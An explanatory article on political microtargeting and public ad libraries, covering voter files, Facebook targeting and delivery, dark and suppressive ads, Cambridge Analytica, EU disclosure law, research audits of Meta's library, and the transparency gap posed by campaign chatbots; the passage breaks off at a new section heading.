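# Political microtargeting, public ad libraries and the auditing of personalised AI persuasion

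## What is political microtargeting, and why does it matter who sees a message?

Political microtargeting means using personal data to choose which narrow groups of voters receive which political message. A campaign can pay a social media platform to show retired people in one town an advertisement about hospital closures and commuters in the next town one about fuel prices, and neither group sees the other's advertisement. Campaigns had long done something similar with direct mail and doorstep canvassing, but the practice became cheap and routine in the 2010s, when platforms such as Facebook sold access to audiences sorted by age, location, interests and behaviour.

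The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, defines microtargeting by how alike the recipients are rather than by the size of the group, a definition it borrows from three researchers based in the Netherlands. The campaign splits a mixed population, such as a neighbourhood, into subgroups whose members share a trait, such as wanting more greenery in the city centre. It then tailors its message to that trait because it expects the trait to make people receptive.

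### How a campaign picks its audience

Political microtargeting usually begins with a list of people. In the United States this is the voter file, a commercial database of nearly every adult. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 required each state to keep a single computerised list of its registered voters. Companies merge those lists, add the official record of who voted in past elections (though not how they voted), and attach consumer data, credit bureau data and their own guesses about each person's politics. The resulting files are reliable on who votes but much less so on voters' other characteristics. *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics*, by Igielnik, Keeter and colleagues, compared five such files with the Pew Research Center's survey panel. Of the panel members searched for, 91% appeared in at least one file. The vendors' estimates matched people's own answers on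 party affiliation in 67% of cases and on race or ethnicity in 79%. Household income was missing or wrong 63% of the time.

British parties start from the electoral register, which they receive by law, and add to it in similar ways. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spent a year examining this practice. According to the ICO's *Democracy disrupted* (2018), all three main parties had run voters' names through software that guesses ethnicity and age, and had used the guesses to choose messages. The parties had doubts about how useful this was.

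The platform then contributes its own data. Facebook is the best-documented case. When the ICO and Panoptykon studied its system between 2017 and 2020, a campaign could describe its audience in several ways. The simplest was to pick attributes from a menu: age, gender, a postcode or a one-mile circle around an address, and more than 1,000 ready-made interests and behaviours. A second tool, Custom Audiences, let the campaign upload email addresses or phone numbers it already held. Facebook matched these to accounts and showed the ad to those users. It told the campaign roughly how many accounts matched, but not which ones. The ICO found that UK parties were uploading voters' contact details this way, and criticised how little they told those voters.

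With Lookalike Audiences, a campaign gave Facebook an existing audience, such as its donors or website visitors, and Facebook searched for other users who resembled them. The campaign did not need to know how they were similar. It could also exclude people by attribute or by name. Custom and Lookalike Audiences both remain in use. *Midterms*, campaigntracker.app's online atlas of advertising in the 2026 US elections, includes them among the criteria reported for ads on Meta, Facebook's parent company. According to *Midterms*, the reporting does not disclose who belongs to a Custom Audience.

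Once a campaign has built its audience, it tests which messages work. In an A/B test, it shows two versions of an ad to comparable groups, counts the clicks or donations, and shifts its spending to the version that gets more. By 2020, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, Facebook could do part of this itself by preparing the version of an ad that each viewer was most likely to respond to.

Most campaigns target voters much less finely than the reputation of microtargeting suggests. *Who Does(n't) Target You?* (2024) covers 2.5 million ads that 54,000 political advertisers ran on Facebook and Instagram around 113 national elections in 95 countries. The advertisers most commonly spent their money on ads with a single targeting criterion. Ads that combined several criteria took a larger share of spending in wealthier countries and under proportional representation. A later chapter on the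 same data, *Who Do Parties Target?* (2026), describes the usual criteria as simple, such as location and demographics.

### Targeting and delivery

A campaign can rarely afford to show an ad to everyone in the audience it selects, so the platform decides which of those people see it. The advertiser's selection of an audience is called targeting, and the platform's choice within that audience is called delivery. Each time a user opens a page with room for an ad, the platform runs an automated auction among the advertisers whose audiences include that user. The result depends on how much each advertiser bids, how the platform predicts the user will respond, and how it rates the ad's quality.

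Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, measured how much the audience that sees an ad can differ from the audience the advertiser targeted. They registered as political advertisers and spent about $13,700 on Facebook ads, running Democratic and Republican content side by side with the same budget and targeting. Registered Democrats made up over 65% of the people who received the Democratic ads, under 40% for the Republican ads, and 47% for politically neutral ads. The price also depended on the ad's content. When the researchers targeted conservative users, an ad for Bernie Sanders cost $15.39 per thousand showings and reached 4,772 people on its first day, while an ad for Donald Trump cost $10.98 and reached 7,588.

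To test whether the skew came from users' own clicks, the team ran an ad that looked neutral to every user but that Facebook's software treated as linking to a particular candidate's site. The skew still appeared, so at least part of the sorting happened before anyone had reacted. This result comes from the researchers' own ads on one platform in 2019, and the skew disappeared when they targeted people who had donated to campaigns. Still, it complicates efforts to regulate targeting, because a campaign that asks for a broad audience leaves more of the choice to the platform. It also means that a record of what the advertiser requested does not show who saw the ad.

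### What invisibility is said to allow

A television spot or newspaper advertisement reaches many people the campaign did not intend it for, including its opponents and the journalists who cover it. In *Platform ad archives*, Leerssen, Ausloos and colleagues (2019) cite an observation by the legal scholar Yochai Benkler and two co-authors that mass-media advertisers had to act "in the public eye" and bear the consequences. By contrast, only the sender, the recipients and the platform know what a targeted platform ad contained, and journalists often call such a message a dark ad. Phone calls and text messages are just as private, so this secrecy did not begin with platforms. PolitiFact, the American fact-checking site, points out that political texts are still hard to trace because phone companies share no database of them.

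Critics worry most often about conflicting promises. *Online Political Microtargeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues, 2018) warns that a party could misleadingly present itself to each voter as a different one-issue party. Voters would then have no common set of promises to hold it to, even if the ads changed few votes. The clearest known case comes from the 2024 US presidential election, though it concerns an opponent's record rather than a party's own programme. 404 Media's *This Is Exactly How an Elon Musk-Funded PAC Is Microtargeting Muslims* documented how a political action committee, Future Coalition PAC, picked its audiences by ZIP code. In parts of Michigan with many Muslim residents, its ads showed Kamala Harris as a close friend of Israel. In parts of Pennsylvania with many Jewish residents, they played up her concern for Palestinians, according to IDJC, a research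 institute at Syracuse University. The committee ticked the boxes for both supporting and opposing Harris on its campaign finance reports, and experts told The Intercept (2024) that nothing prevents a group from doing so.

Nobody can say with confidence how common this is. The Panoptykon Foundation looked for contradictory messages in 17,673 ads from parties and candidates in Poland's 2019 parliamentary election and found none. Most of the ads promoted a candidate's image.

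Microtargeting can also make deception harder to counter. A false claim on television invites a rebuttal from the other side within hours, but the same claim shown to 3,000 chosen people may get none because the rival campaign does not know about it.

Some messages that the wider public doesn't see are meant to discourage voting. In *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) recorded the digital ads that 10,441 Americans saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election, then checked official records to see who had voted. Groups that had filed no report with the Federal Election Commission ran ads with messages such as "Boycott the Election". These reached nonwhite people in majority-nonwhite counties of battleground states far more than white people in white-majority counties elsewhere, and one of the targeting keywords was "Martin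 Luther King Jr." Exposure was associated with a 1.9% drop in turnout across the population, and turnout in the targeted segment was 14.2% lower than among its counterparts. The evidence about who received the ads is stronger than the evidence about their effect on turnout, because the researchers did not assign exposure at random. Other differences between people who saw the ads and people who didn't could explain part of the turnout gap.

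Both advertisers and platforms can discriminate. An advertiser can exclude an ethnic group on purpose, and earlier experiments that Ali and colleagues cite show that a platform's ad delivery can skew by race and gender even when the advertiser wants a balanced audience. Hardly anyone will complain, because people do not notice an ad they never received.

The last harm is hidden funding. Platforms made it easy to buy political ads from abroad or under a misleading name, as buyers linked to Russia did in 2016. Domestic sponsors can hide too. Building America's Future, the organisation behind the contradictory Harris ads, does not have to name its donors, according to The Hill's *Super PAC hits Harris with contradictory ads on Israel*. The public learned of Elon Musk's funding from a newspaper report. Publishing every ad in full would not reveal such funders.

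### Brexit, the 2016 election and Cambridge Analytica

Specialists had discussed most of this for years before the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union and Donald Trump's election that year brought it to general attention. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy in the British group SCL, had obtained the Facebook data of tens of millions of people. Many people came to believe that the company had used secret psychological profiles to swing both votes.

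The ICO seized the company's servers and reviewed 700 terabytes of material and more than 300,000 documents. In its final account, a letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) confirmed much of the first half of the story. An academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had built a personality quiz that about 300,000 Facebook users took. The app collected data on them and their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. Kogan's company sold data and personality predictions on about 30 million US voters to SCL, which matched the voters by name, date of birth and location to the voter files and consumer data it already held. SCL then scored people on partisanship and other traits and grouped similar people as possible targets for ads. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty.

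The evidence for the second half of the story was weaker. The company's methods were mostly standard ones from freely available software, and the ICO thought the predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data. Some of the company's own staff were sceptical. Its claim to have 5,000 data points on every American adult appears to have been an exaggeration. The ICO suspected that Kogan's data had played some part in the 2016 US campaign, but could not determine whether any particular ad used it. The data Kogan passed on covered American voters, so the Brexit referendum campaigns could not have used it. Vote Leave, the main Leave campaign, gave personal data to a Canadian contractor, AggregateIQ, which used it to build lookalike audiences with Facebook's standard tools.

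None of this shows whether targeted ads changed either result, and Leerssen and colleagues also call the effect of the Russian purchases debatable. Lack of access to the disputed ads was a clearer problem. Facebook gave legislators in both countries selected data on them, but only well over a year after the votes. Facebook, Google and Twitter opened public ad libraries in 2018 under the threat of legislation.

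### A message written for one reader

All of the techniques above distribute messages that someone prepared in advance. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, instead generates each reply piece by piece, without selecting from a stock of ready answers. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. The system picks one, usually with some randomness weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

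The text that goes into the calculation normally begins with instructions from the operator, the company or campaign that makes the system available to people. The operator is often different from the provider, the firm that develops the model. The operator may add source material, such as a candidate's policy papers. The conversation so far follows, including the user's latest question, along with notes from earlier conversations with the same person if the system has a memory function.

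Suppose two voters ask a campaign's texting system what its candidate will do about rents. One mentioned last week that she lets out a flat, and the other has just written that his lease ends in June. The system uses the same instructions and policy papers for both, yet the first voter may read about tax relief for repairs and the second about limits on eviction, and both answers may be accurate. Even two people with identical histories can receive different wording, because the system's output is partly random. No campaign worker chose which voter would get which message, or read the messages before they were sent. The voters provided the personal data that shaped the replies in their conversations with the system.

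CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns in the 2026 US midterms using AI texting to hear from more voters than before, and sometimes to persuade them. How well such messages persuade still has to be measured, but they are already harder for outsiders to see than a dark ad. If an advertiser runs forty variants of an ad, a platform could publish all forty, whereas a campaign's chatbot may write a new text with every reply. When the chatbot is a general assistant, there may be no campaign behind the political answer at all. It is an open question whether tools built to expose hidden ads can also expose these conversations.

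## What does a public ad library record?

A public ad library is a searchable database with one entry for each advertisement. A typical entry for a political ad contains a copy of the ad, the sponsor's name, the dates it ran, what it cost, how many times people saw it, and a rough breakdown of the audience by age, sex and place. The advertiser supplies some of this and the platform supplies the rest, so some parts of an entry are more reliable than others.

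### One entry, field by field

Meta's Ad Library covers Facebook and Instagram, and anyone can search it in a web browser. Authorised users can also search it with their own software through an application programming interface (API). Meta's developer reference page *Archived Ad* lists the fields of an entry.

The entry includes the advertiser's own material: the ad's text, captions and link titles, and a link to a copy with the images or video. Advertisers sometimes run one ad in several versions, so the text field is a list that can hold the wording of each.

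The sponsor field names the Facebook page that ran the ad and, for political ads, the person or organisation that funded it. The advertiser supplies the funder's name, which users see after the words "Paid for by". Advertisers must first prove to Meta who they are and where they live, and Meta also asks US advertisers for an identifier such as a Federal Election Commission number or a tax number. Facebook introduced a new process for these disclaimers in 2019. Harbath and Schiff (2019), in *Updates to Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics in the US*, argued that advertisers should not be able to "cover up who is paying for ads". Meta's checks can confirm that an organisation exists, but an organisation with secret donors can still pass them.

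The entry gives the start and stop times the advertiser chose. If the stop time is blank, the ad runs until the advertiser ends it or the money runs out.

Meta supplies the spending and view figures and publishes them as ranges. Views are counted as impressions, the number of times the ad appeared on a screen, so one person can account for several. An ad in the $100–499 spending band and the 10,000–50,000 impressions band could have cost from $2 to $50 per thousand impressions. Ranges this wide would hide the price gap that Ali and colleagues found between their Sanders and Trump ads.

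Meta also shows what share of the people an ad reached were in each of six age bands, from 18–24 to 65 and over, what share were men and women, and what share were in each region, such as a US state. The only targeting information in the public entry for a US ad is an estimate of how many accounts fitted the advertiser's criteria. For the ad about hospital closures that a campaign shows to retired people in one town, the entry would show an audience mostly over 65 in a particular state, but not the town. For ads in the EU and the UK, Meta also publishes the ages, genders and locations that the advertiser selected. Fuller targeting data exists for political ads in more than 120 countries since August 2020, but Meta's *Ad Library Tools* limits it to approved researchers.

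Most of these fields appear only after an ad has been identified as political. That depends first on the advertiser, who must attach the disclaimer. Under Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, the company's reviewers and software reject a political ad that lacks one. If such an ad is already running, automated systems or users may flag it, and Meta then stops it and adds it to the library. These checks concern the disclaimer. Nobody outside the company can recalculate the spending or audience figures from the entry, because it contains only totals.

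Meta's ad library keeps political ads for seven years. According to Meta's *Ad Library API*, the search tool looks for keywords in an ad's text, images and video audio, but does not translate them. A search by funder requires the complete name, so "Maria" will not find ads paid for by "Maria C. Lee for America".

### From a US bill to voluntary libraries

These entries are modelled on the Honest Ads Act, which Congress never passed. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Mark Warner and John McCain proposed it on 19 October 2017, while Congress was investigating Russian ad purchases in the 2016 election. The bill would have required large platforms to keep and publish, in machine-readable form, "a complete record of any request to purchase" a political ad. Since the wording covers requests, the record would presumably have included ads that a platform rejected.

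Facebook announced its library a few days after the senators published the bill, and opened it in May 2018. Google and Twitter followed the same year. Leerssen and colleagues describe these voluntary libraries as an attempt to prevent binding rules, since platforms had no immediate commercial reason to publish the data. They also cite reporters who claimed that Facebook lobbied against the bill while supporting it in public.

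Each company decided for itself what counted as political, how to verify buyers and which countries to include. By 2019 Facebook and Twitter offered worldwide coverage, though some functions were limited to certain regions. Google covered only the United States, the EU and India. Some companies stopped selling political ads rather than comply with disclosure laws. Google did so in Canada after the country required platforms to keep public registers of these ads in December 2018. Google and Facebook also banned political ads in Washington State, and Meta still bars ads about the state's elections.

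Europe's first step was again partly voluntary. Google, Facebook and Twitter signed the European Commission's 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation, which committed them to building ad libraries, among other things. The EU has since replaced that commitment with two laws.

### What EU law requires

The broader of the two is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Its Article 39 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and covers commercial as well as political advertising. Each company must run a public library that people can search by several criteria at once and query through an API. It must keep each ad there while the ad runs and for one year after it last appears. The entry must give the ad's content, the person or organisation on whose behalf it ran, the payer if different, the dates, the main targeting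 criteria and the number of people reached. The entry does not have to give the price, and the company must keep recipients' personal data out of the library.

The second law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), deals only with political advertising but regulates it much more extensively. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025 and covers local newspapers and radio stations as well as platforms. Anyone who publishes a political ad must attach a label and a transparency notice to it.

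The label states that the ad is political, who sponsored it, who controls the sponsor, which election or law it concerns, and whether anyone used personal data to target or deliver it. It must stay on the ad when people share it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1410* (2025) sets the format. A video must either show the full label throughout, or fill the screen with it for at least three seconds and show the sponsor's name and a link the rest of the time. A speaker must read an audio label in a formal tone with no background sound.

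The transparency notice is a longer form that the label links to. The European Commission's template has 16 numbered items, and the last three apply only to online ads that use personal data for targeting or delivery. The EPP Group, the centre-right group in the European Parliament, completed one for an ad due to run from 15 to 21 December 2025. The EPP Group's *Transparency Notice* (2025) puts the cost of the ad at €492 and of the whole campaign at €10,386.74, excluding VAT, and lists the funding source as public money from within the EU. Its heading names the outlet, LMFM, a local radio station in Ireland. The notice does not include the ad, so readers cannot learn the ad's message from it.

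Another EPP Group *Transparency Notice* explains how the group calculates the cost of an online ad. The group multiplies the number of impressions, taken from the publisher's own reports, by an agreed price per thousand. An error in the publisher's count would therefore affect the reported cost as well as the reported views.

The Regulation divides responsibility for these facts among several parties. The table sets its requirements beside Meta's public entry for a US political ad. (Meta has stopped accepting almost all political ads in the EU.)

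| Part of the record | Meta's entry | EU transparency notice | Responsible under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Funder's name | Name and contact details of the sponsor, of whoever controls it, and of the payer if different | Sponsor |
| Dates | Start and stop times | Planned period of publication | Sponsor |
| Cost | A range | Totals for the ad and the campaign, with the method of calculation | Publisher |
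| Source of the money | Not included | Public or private, from inside or outside the EU | Sponsor |
| Views | A range | Number of views and engagements, where technically feasible | Publisher |
| Audience | Shares by age, gender and region | Groups targeted, types of personal data used, and criteria for including or excluding people | Whoever controls the personal data |

In the audience row, Meta's figures show who received the ad, while the EU notice mainly describes how the advertiser and platform chose those people. Neither includes the recipients' political party, so neither would have revealed the partisan sorting that Ali and colleagues measured.

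Publishers must make sure every required item is present, but they do not have to investigate each sponsor from scratch. If a sponsor's declaration is obviously wrong, they must ask for a correction. If they learn in any other way that a notice is wrong, they must try to get it fixed and withdraw the ad if that fails. National authorities can demand the underlying records, normally within eight working days, or within 48 hours in the last month before an election. They can impose fines of up to 6% of a sponsor's or company's annual income or worldwide turnover. Publishers must keep the notices, and every change to them, for seven years after the ad last appeared.

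The Regulation also limits the targeting itself. An advertiser or platform may use personal data to target or deliver an online political ad only if it collected the data directly from the person, who gave explicit, separate consent for its use in political advertising. The Regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, ethnicity or religion, even with consent. It also bans targeting people known to be at least a year below voting age. These rules prohibit much of the American practice of matching voters to consumer data bought from other companies. Parties can still send newsletters to their own members and subscribers if they do not use personal data to choose among them.

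The notice must describe any AI used to target or deliver the ad, but it has no item for AI used to write it. Meta's rules also leave out AI-written text, though they require political advertisers to disclose certain realistic images, video and audio made with AI.

### The European repository

Under these rules a researcher who wants to compare ads across publishers still has to find each notice separately. The Regulation therefore provides for a single European repository of all online political ads published in the EU or directed at people there. Leerssen and colleagues trace a proposal for a central, non-profit "clearing house" to Solon Barocas in 2012, before the platforms had ad libraries.

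The largest platforms must make their ads available through the repository as soon as they publish them, and other online publishers must do so within 72 hours. The ads and their notices remain available for seven years after the ads are last shown, six years longer than Article 39 requires.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/818* (2026), adopted on 9 April, fixes the metadata, the structured facts that publishers must file about each ad:

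- information that identifies the ad;
- a permanent web address for the ad, where one exists;
- the language of the metadata;
- the contents of the transparency notice.

Publishers have some freedom in how they identify an ad. The Commission suggests using the ad's text, a transcript, links to the media files or a unique number, along with the name of the platform that carried it. Before filing, a publisher must log in through the Commission's identity service and obtain authorisation. Its software can then send entries automatically through an API, in a standard data format such as XML or JSON. A corrected entry keeps the same identifier but gets a new version number, so users can tell it has changed.

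The repository's software will reject entries that break the format, but it cannot check whether an entry names the real sponsor. The 2024 Regulation exempts the Commission from liability for the accuracy of what publishers submit.

According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, a pilot version of the repository opened on 12 October 2026, and the Commission will announce on the repository's website when the first full version will start. Publishers have had to produce notices for more than a year without a finished central database to put them in.

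### Enforcement, publicity and deterrence

In 2019, Leerssen and colleagues expected that publishing this information would make advertisers and platforms accountable to the law and to public opinion.

Legal accountability begins when someone searches the library and finds an ad that breaks a rule. That person might work for a regulator, a civil rights group or a rival campaign. They can sue or alert the authorities, but it is usually cheaper to report the ad to the platform, which can remove it without a court order. People can also report ads that break only the platform's own standards. The 2024 Regulation has since required publishers to offer a free way to report an ad, and in the month before an election larger ones must deal with a complete report about it within 48 hours.

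Publicity matters most when an ad is legal but the sponsor would not want everyone to see it. American journalists have long fact-checked television campaign ads, and Leerssen and colleagues thought ad libraries could help them do the same online. Bad press might lead a campaign or platform to change its conduct, or persuade legislators to change the law. The contradictory ads about Kamala Harris in 2024 seem to have broken no rule, so publicity suits them better than enforcement. A regulator looking for illegal foreign money can start from the sponsor and the source of funds, but a journalist can only find a contradiction by comparing the text and audience of two ads.

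Both routes could also act as a deterrent, because a campaign that knows its opponents can read every ad may drop the worst ones before anyone complains. Leerssen and colleagues compare this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates behave because a guard might be watching. They present deterrence as a theoretical possibility and did not measure it. They also say the whole scheme depends on capable people having the time and motivation to search, and enough influence for their findings to matter. Disclosure can also come too late to affect the vote. A smaller publisher that first runs an ad on the Friday before a Sunday election can file it on Monday, after the polls have closed, and still meet the 72-hour deadline.

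### Four assumptions in every entry

An entry can include a copy of the ad because the advertiser finishes the ad before anyone sees it. The ad may have several versions, as Meta's list of texts allows, but their number is limited, so the entry can include them all.

The form also needs an identifiable sponsor. The 2024 Regulation defines the sponsor as the person at whose request, or on whose behalf, others prepare or spread the ad. That person can lie or hide behind another organisation, so the notice must also state who controls the sponsor. Both requirements rest on the assumption that somebody wanted the message sent.

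The third assumption is that someone bought the ad. A sponsor who buys an ad has to deal with the platform, which can ask for identification and refuse to run the ad without it. The Honest Ads Act tied its entire record to requests to buy ads. EU law also covers political messages that a party produces and spreads with its own staff, but much of the notice it requires still concerns payments.

Finally, library entries are designed for ads with many recipients. Percentages by age, sex and region reveal little about any one of 10,000 people, but they describe the recipient when there is only one. If a library held the campaign chatbot's reply to the voter who lets out a flat, the entry would list her age band, sex and region at 100% each, next to a text that may mention her flat. A platform could not publish that entry in an Article 39 library without breaking the ban on recipients' personal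 data.

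## What have ad libraries revealed, and what have they missed?

Ordinary Facebook ads fit all four assumptions behind a library entry, yet the libraries have recorded them unevenly. The libraries give researchers and reporters a fair picture of what parties say and roughly what they spend. They show much less about who was behind an ad and why particular people saw it, and many political ads were never recorded as political.

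### What researchers and journalists found

The German federal election of September 2021 shows what researchers can do with detailed ad records. In *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2024) examined 81,549 ads that the six main parties and their candidates ran between July and election day. The ads cost about €9.8 million and appeared on screens more than 1.1 billion times. The researchers took each ad's text, cost and audience from Meta's public library, then looked up the same ads in Meta's restricted targeting dataset.

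Nearly three-quarters of the ads (72.3%) used some form of targeting beyond age, gender and location. More than half of the money went on ads that excluded people, for example because of their interests or employer. The parties then let Meta choose which of the remaining people saw the ads.

The team could compare the audience each party targeted with the audience its ads reached. Every party except the far-right AfD reached a younger audience than it had targeted. The AfD's ads reached 12.9% more men than the party had targeted, while the Greens' ads reached 5% more women and 8% fewer men. The researchers could not repeat the comparison for interests or political views, because Meta does not break down the actual audience by either.

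Parties also got different numbers of views for their money. The average ad got 127 views per euro, but the Greens got only 36 and the AfD got 203. Bär and colleagues suspect that Meta's delivery system favours populist parties, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on audiences. They had to estimate each ad's cost and views from the midpoints of Meta's ranges, and they note that Green voters have above-average incomes and may cost more to reach. A statistical model using all the available data explained only 40% of the variation in views per euro. The FDP, a pro-business liberal party, had the largest unexplained advantage in that model, with about 13 extra views per euro compared with 3 for the AfD. These differences are hard to interpret because the model also used the party's name as an input.

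Journalists have mostly worked with the public part of the library, using it to follow money and check claims. Jeremy Merrill compared spending with views and found that Facebook had charged Joe Biden's campaign higher average rates than Donald Trump's. Ryan Mac found that Facebook had let Trump's campaign run many ads that broke its own rules on clickbait. In Britain, the spending data helped expose candidates who broke campaign finance law in the 2019 general election.

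Such stories were a minority of the coverage. Between May 2018 and August 2020, at least 203 articles in American, British, German and Dutch newspapers and magazines mentioned Facebook's library. In 118, the writer only described the library or reported a change to it. Of the 85 that used its data, 50 covered campaign spending or messages without alleging any wrongdoing. Most of the other 35 were about misleading or hateful ads and sponsors with misleading names. Only two criticised the way an ad was personalised. Reporters were keen to investigate targeting, but the library gave them almost no information about it. The count leaves out online outlets such as ProPublica and BuzzFeed News, which used the library often.

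### Political ads that Facebook missed

An ad enters the political part of Facebook's library if the advertiser declares it or if Facebook catches it. In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) measured how often this process fails. They visited the library's website every day from July 2020 to February 2021 and copied every active ad, political or not, from pages that had run at least one political ad. They used the website because the library's API returns only ads that Facebook has already identified as political. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages. About 4.2 million of the ads carried a political label.

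Advertisers had declared most of those 4.2 million ads themselves, so Facebook's own judgement matters only for the rest. To find ads that Facebook missed, the team looked at pages that were plainly political, such as those of parties and candidates. Facebook's rules require these pages to declare every ad. They left 122,973 undeclared, and Facebook caught 6,010 of those (about 5%) within two weeks.

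The team also looked for ads that Facebook had wrongly flagged as political. Three of the researchers read a random sample of 300 American ads that Facebook had flagged as undeclared political ads. They judged 55% to be non-political and 22% to be political, and could not agree on the remaining 23%. Many of the mistakes involved health notices about COVID-19 or ordinary commercial products. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes an ad for new cars from a Ford dealer in Las Vegas. The three researchers were applying the same written rule, so their disagreements suggest that some of the trouble lies in the definition of a political ad, which depends on whether the ad tries to influence public opinion.

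The share of political ads that Facebook missed varied greatly by country. Of all ads from plainly political pages, including ads the pages had declared, Facebook missed 0.85% in the United States but between 30% and 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia. Le Pochat and colleagues suggest that Facebook's software may work less well in some languages and may not recognise locally sensitive topics, but they could not separate these causes from others, such as extra attention during an election.

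The true number of missed ads is probably higher, because the study left out advertisers that never declared an ad and never got caught. However, the researchers could not see ads that Facebook rejected before they ran, so the figures cover only ads that passed its first check.

A political ad that the platform failed to identify as political disappeared from the library as soon as it stopped running, so journalists and regulators could not find it there later. The EU's Digital Services Act has since narrowed this gap in Europe because its one-year retention rule also covers commercial ads. A missed political ad would still lack the political label, however.

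### False and missing sponsors

When Facebook catches an undeclared ad, it adds the ad to the library with a note that it ran without a disclaimer, so the public never learns who paid for it. The 72,678 ads that Facebook flagged this way during the audit had already cost between $12 million and $21 million and appeared more than 2 billion times. More than half were probably not political, but the others should have carried a disclaimer.

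A declared ad may name a false sponsor. Laura Edelson and other researchers studied the American part of Facebook's library between May 2018 and June 2019. According to Le Pochat and colleagues, the study found that advertisers could avoid disclosure by entering erroneous disclaimers or by coordinating without saying so. Reporters who looked into "Paid for by" names found some organisations that did not exist and others that were fronts for somebody else. One reporter, Nick Garber, had to look well beyond the library to connect the named sponsor of some ads to a much larger parent organisation.

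Much of this evidence predates the stricter identity checks Facebook introduced in 2019, and nobody has an error rate for how often the named sponsor is wrong that is comparable to the one for missed ads. Researchers can judge whether an ad is political from its text, but they need company records, tax filings or a source inside the organisation to judge whether the named sponsor is the real one.

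### Targeting that outsiders have to guess

Before 2022, anyone who wanted to know how a campaign had targeted its ads had to infer it from who saw them. Mehta and Erickson (2022) tried this in *Can online political targeting be rendered transparent?*, using 234 Brexit ads that ran in the UK between 10 and 24 April 2019, shortly before the European Parliament elections. They recorded everything the ad library showed about each ad and sorted the ads by their position on Brexit.

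The 132 ads for remaining in the EU reached mostly younger people and women. The 43 ads for leaving reached people over 45, and more men than women. Leave ads cost an estimated £13.89 per thousand views, Remain ads £10.36, and the 59 ads with no clear position £4.95. These patterns would be expected whether the campaigns targeted their likely supporters or targeted nobody in particular and Facebook showed each ad to the people most likely to respond. The library's entries could not show which had happened. They also divided the UK only into its four nations, so they could not show whether a campaign had concentrated on certain towns.

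The library revealed small-scale spending that official spending reports do not. About 65% of the ads cost less than £100, while the threshold for reporting campaign spending to the Electoral Commission was £20,000 in England. Mehta and Erickson point out that a small group could reach a large online audience without filing a report. Their sample is small and covers only one fortnight, and all the prices are based on Facebook's spending ranges.

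In May 2022 the website of Meta's ad library began to show which targeting criteria each political advertiser had used and what share of its budget had gone on ads using each one. A few months earlier, Meta had removed the options to target people by interests connected with political affiliation, race, religion and other sensitive subjects. Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, used the new information to find out whether campaigns had switched to proxies. A proxy is an interest that looks harmless, such as a musician or a television programme, but is much more common in one party or ethnic group than in another.

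The team first measured how well each interest worked as a proxy. It obtained voter records from seven southern states where voters report their own race. It drew random lists of two million Democrats and two million Republicans from these records, along with lists of white, Black and Hispanic voters, and uploaded each list to Facebook as a Custom Audience. Without buying any ads, it then used Facebook's planning tool, which shows advertisers how many people an ad might reach, to estimate how many people on each list had a given interest.

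They turned each pair of estimates into a score, (*r* − *d*) / (*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of Republicans with an interest and *d* is the share of Democrats. The score runs from −1, when only Democrats have the interest, to 1, when only Republicans do. Facebook estimated that 12.3% of the Republicans and 5.2% of the Democrats were interested in the musician Ted Nugent, which gives a score of about 0.4.

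The team then examined all 22,479 accounts that ran political ads to Americans in the month before the 2022 midterm elections. Advertisers spent $3.7 million on ads that excluded people interested in the musician Kid Rock, $3 million on ads that excluded people interested in Nugent, and $1.2 million on ads aimed at people interested in The Shade Room, a celebrity news company with a largely Black audience. These sums overlap because an ad that uses several interests counts towards each. Among the interests that Republican-leaning accounts targeted, 46.7% leaned Republican and 9.6% leaned Democratic. Democratic-leaning accounts also preferred Democratic-leaning interests, but by a smaller margin.

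None of these interests isolates one party or ethnic group, so the proxies are less precise than the options Meta removed. The study is still good evidence that removing a targeting option does not stop campaigns from pursuing the same people. It also shows a gap in the library's new disclosure, which reports targeting as weekly totals for each advertiser and does not link the criteria to individual ads. If an advertiser runs two ads in a week and targets two interests, such as the public broadcaster NPR and the reality show *Duck Dynasty*, a reader cannot tell whether both audiences saw the same thing or each was sent a different ad, which is what critics of microtargeting mainly worry about.

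### Delivery that no entry shows

The library reveals even less about the platform's own choices. In a 2019 experiment, Ali and colleagues ran their own ads and found that an ad's content changes who receives it even when the targeting stays the same, which the library could not have revealed.

One version of the experiment targeted equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, as labelled by Facebook. Liberals made up over 60% of the people who received the Democratic ads, compared with 25% for the Republican ads. A neutral political ad cost almost the same to show to each group, at $12.07 per thousand views for liberals and $12.65 for conservatives, so the skew is unlikely to have arisen merely because the two groups used Facebook differently. The campaigns may not know about the effect, because Facebook's reports to advertisers do not break down an ad's audience by political leaning either.

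The German study by Bär and colleagues covered real campaigns on a large scale, but some of the gap it found between targeted and actual audiences may reflect who spends the most time on Facebook and Instagram. Ali and colleagues ruled out such explanations in their experiment by changing one thing at a time, though only for a small set of their own ads. Both studies needed data that wasn't in the public library.

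### Searching for an ad

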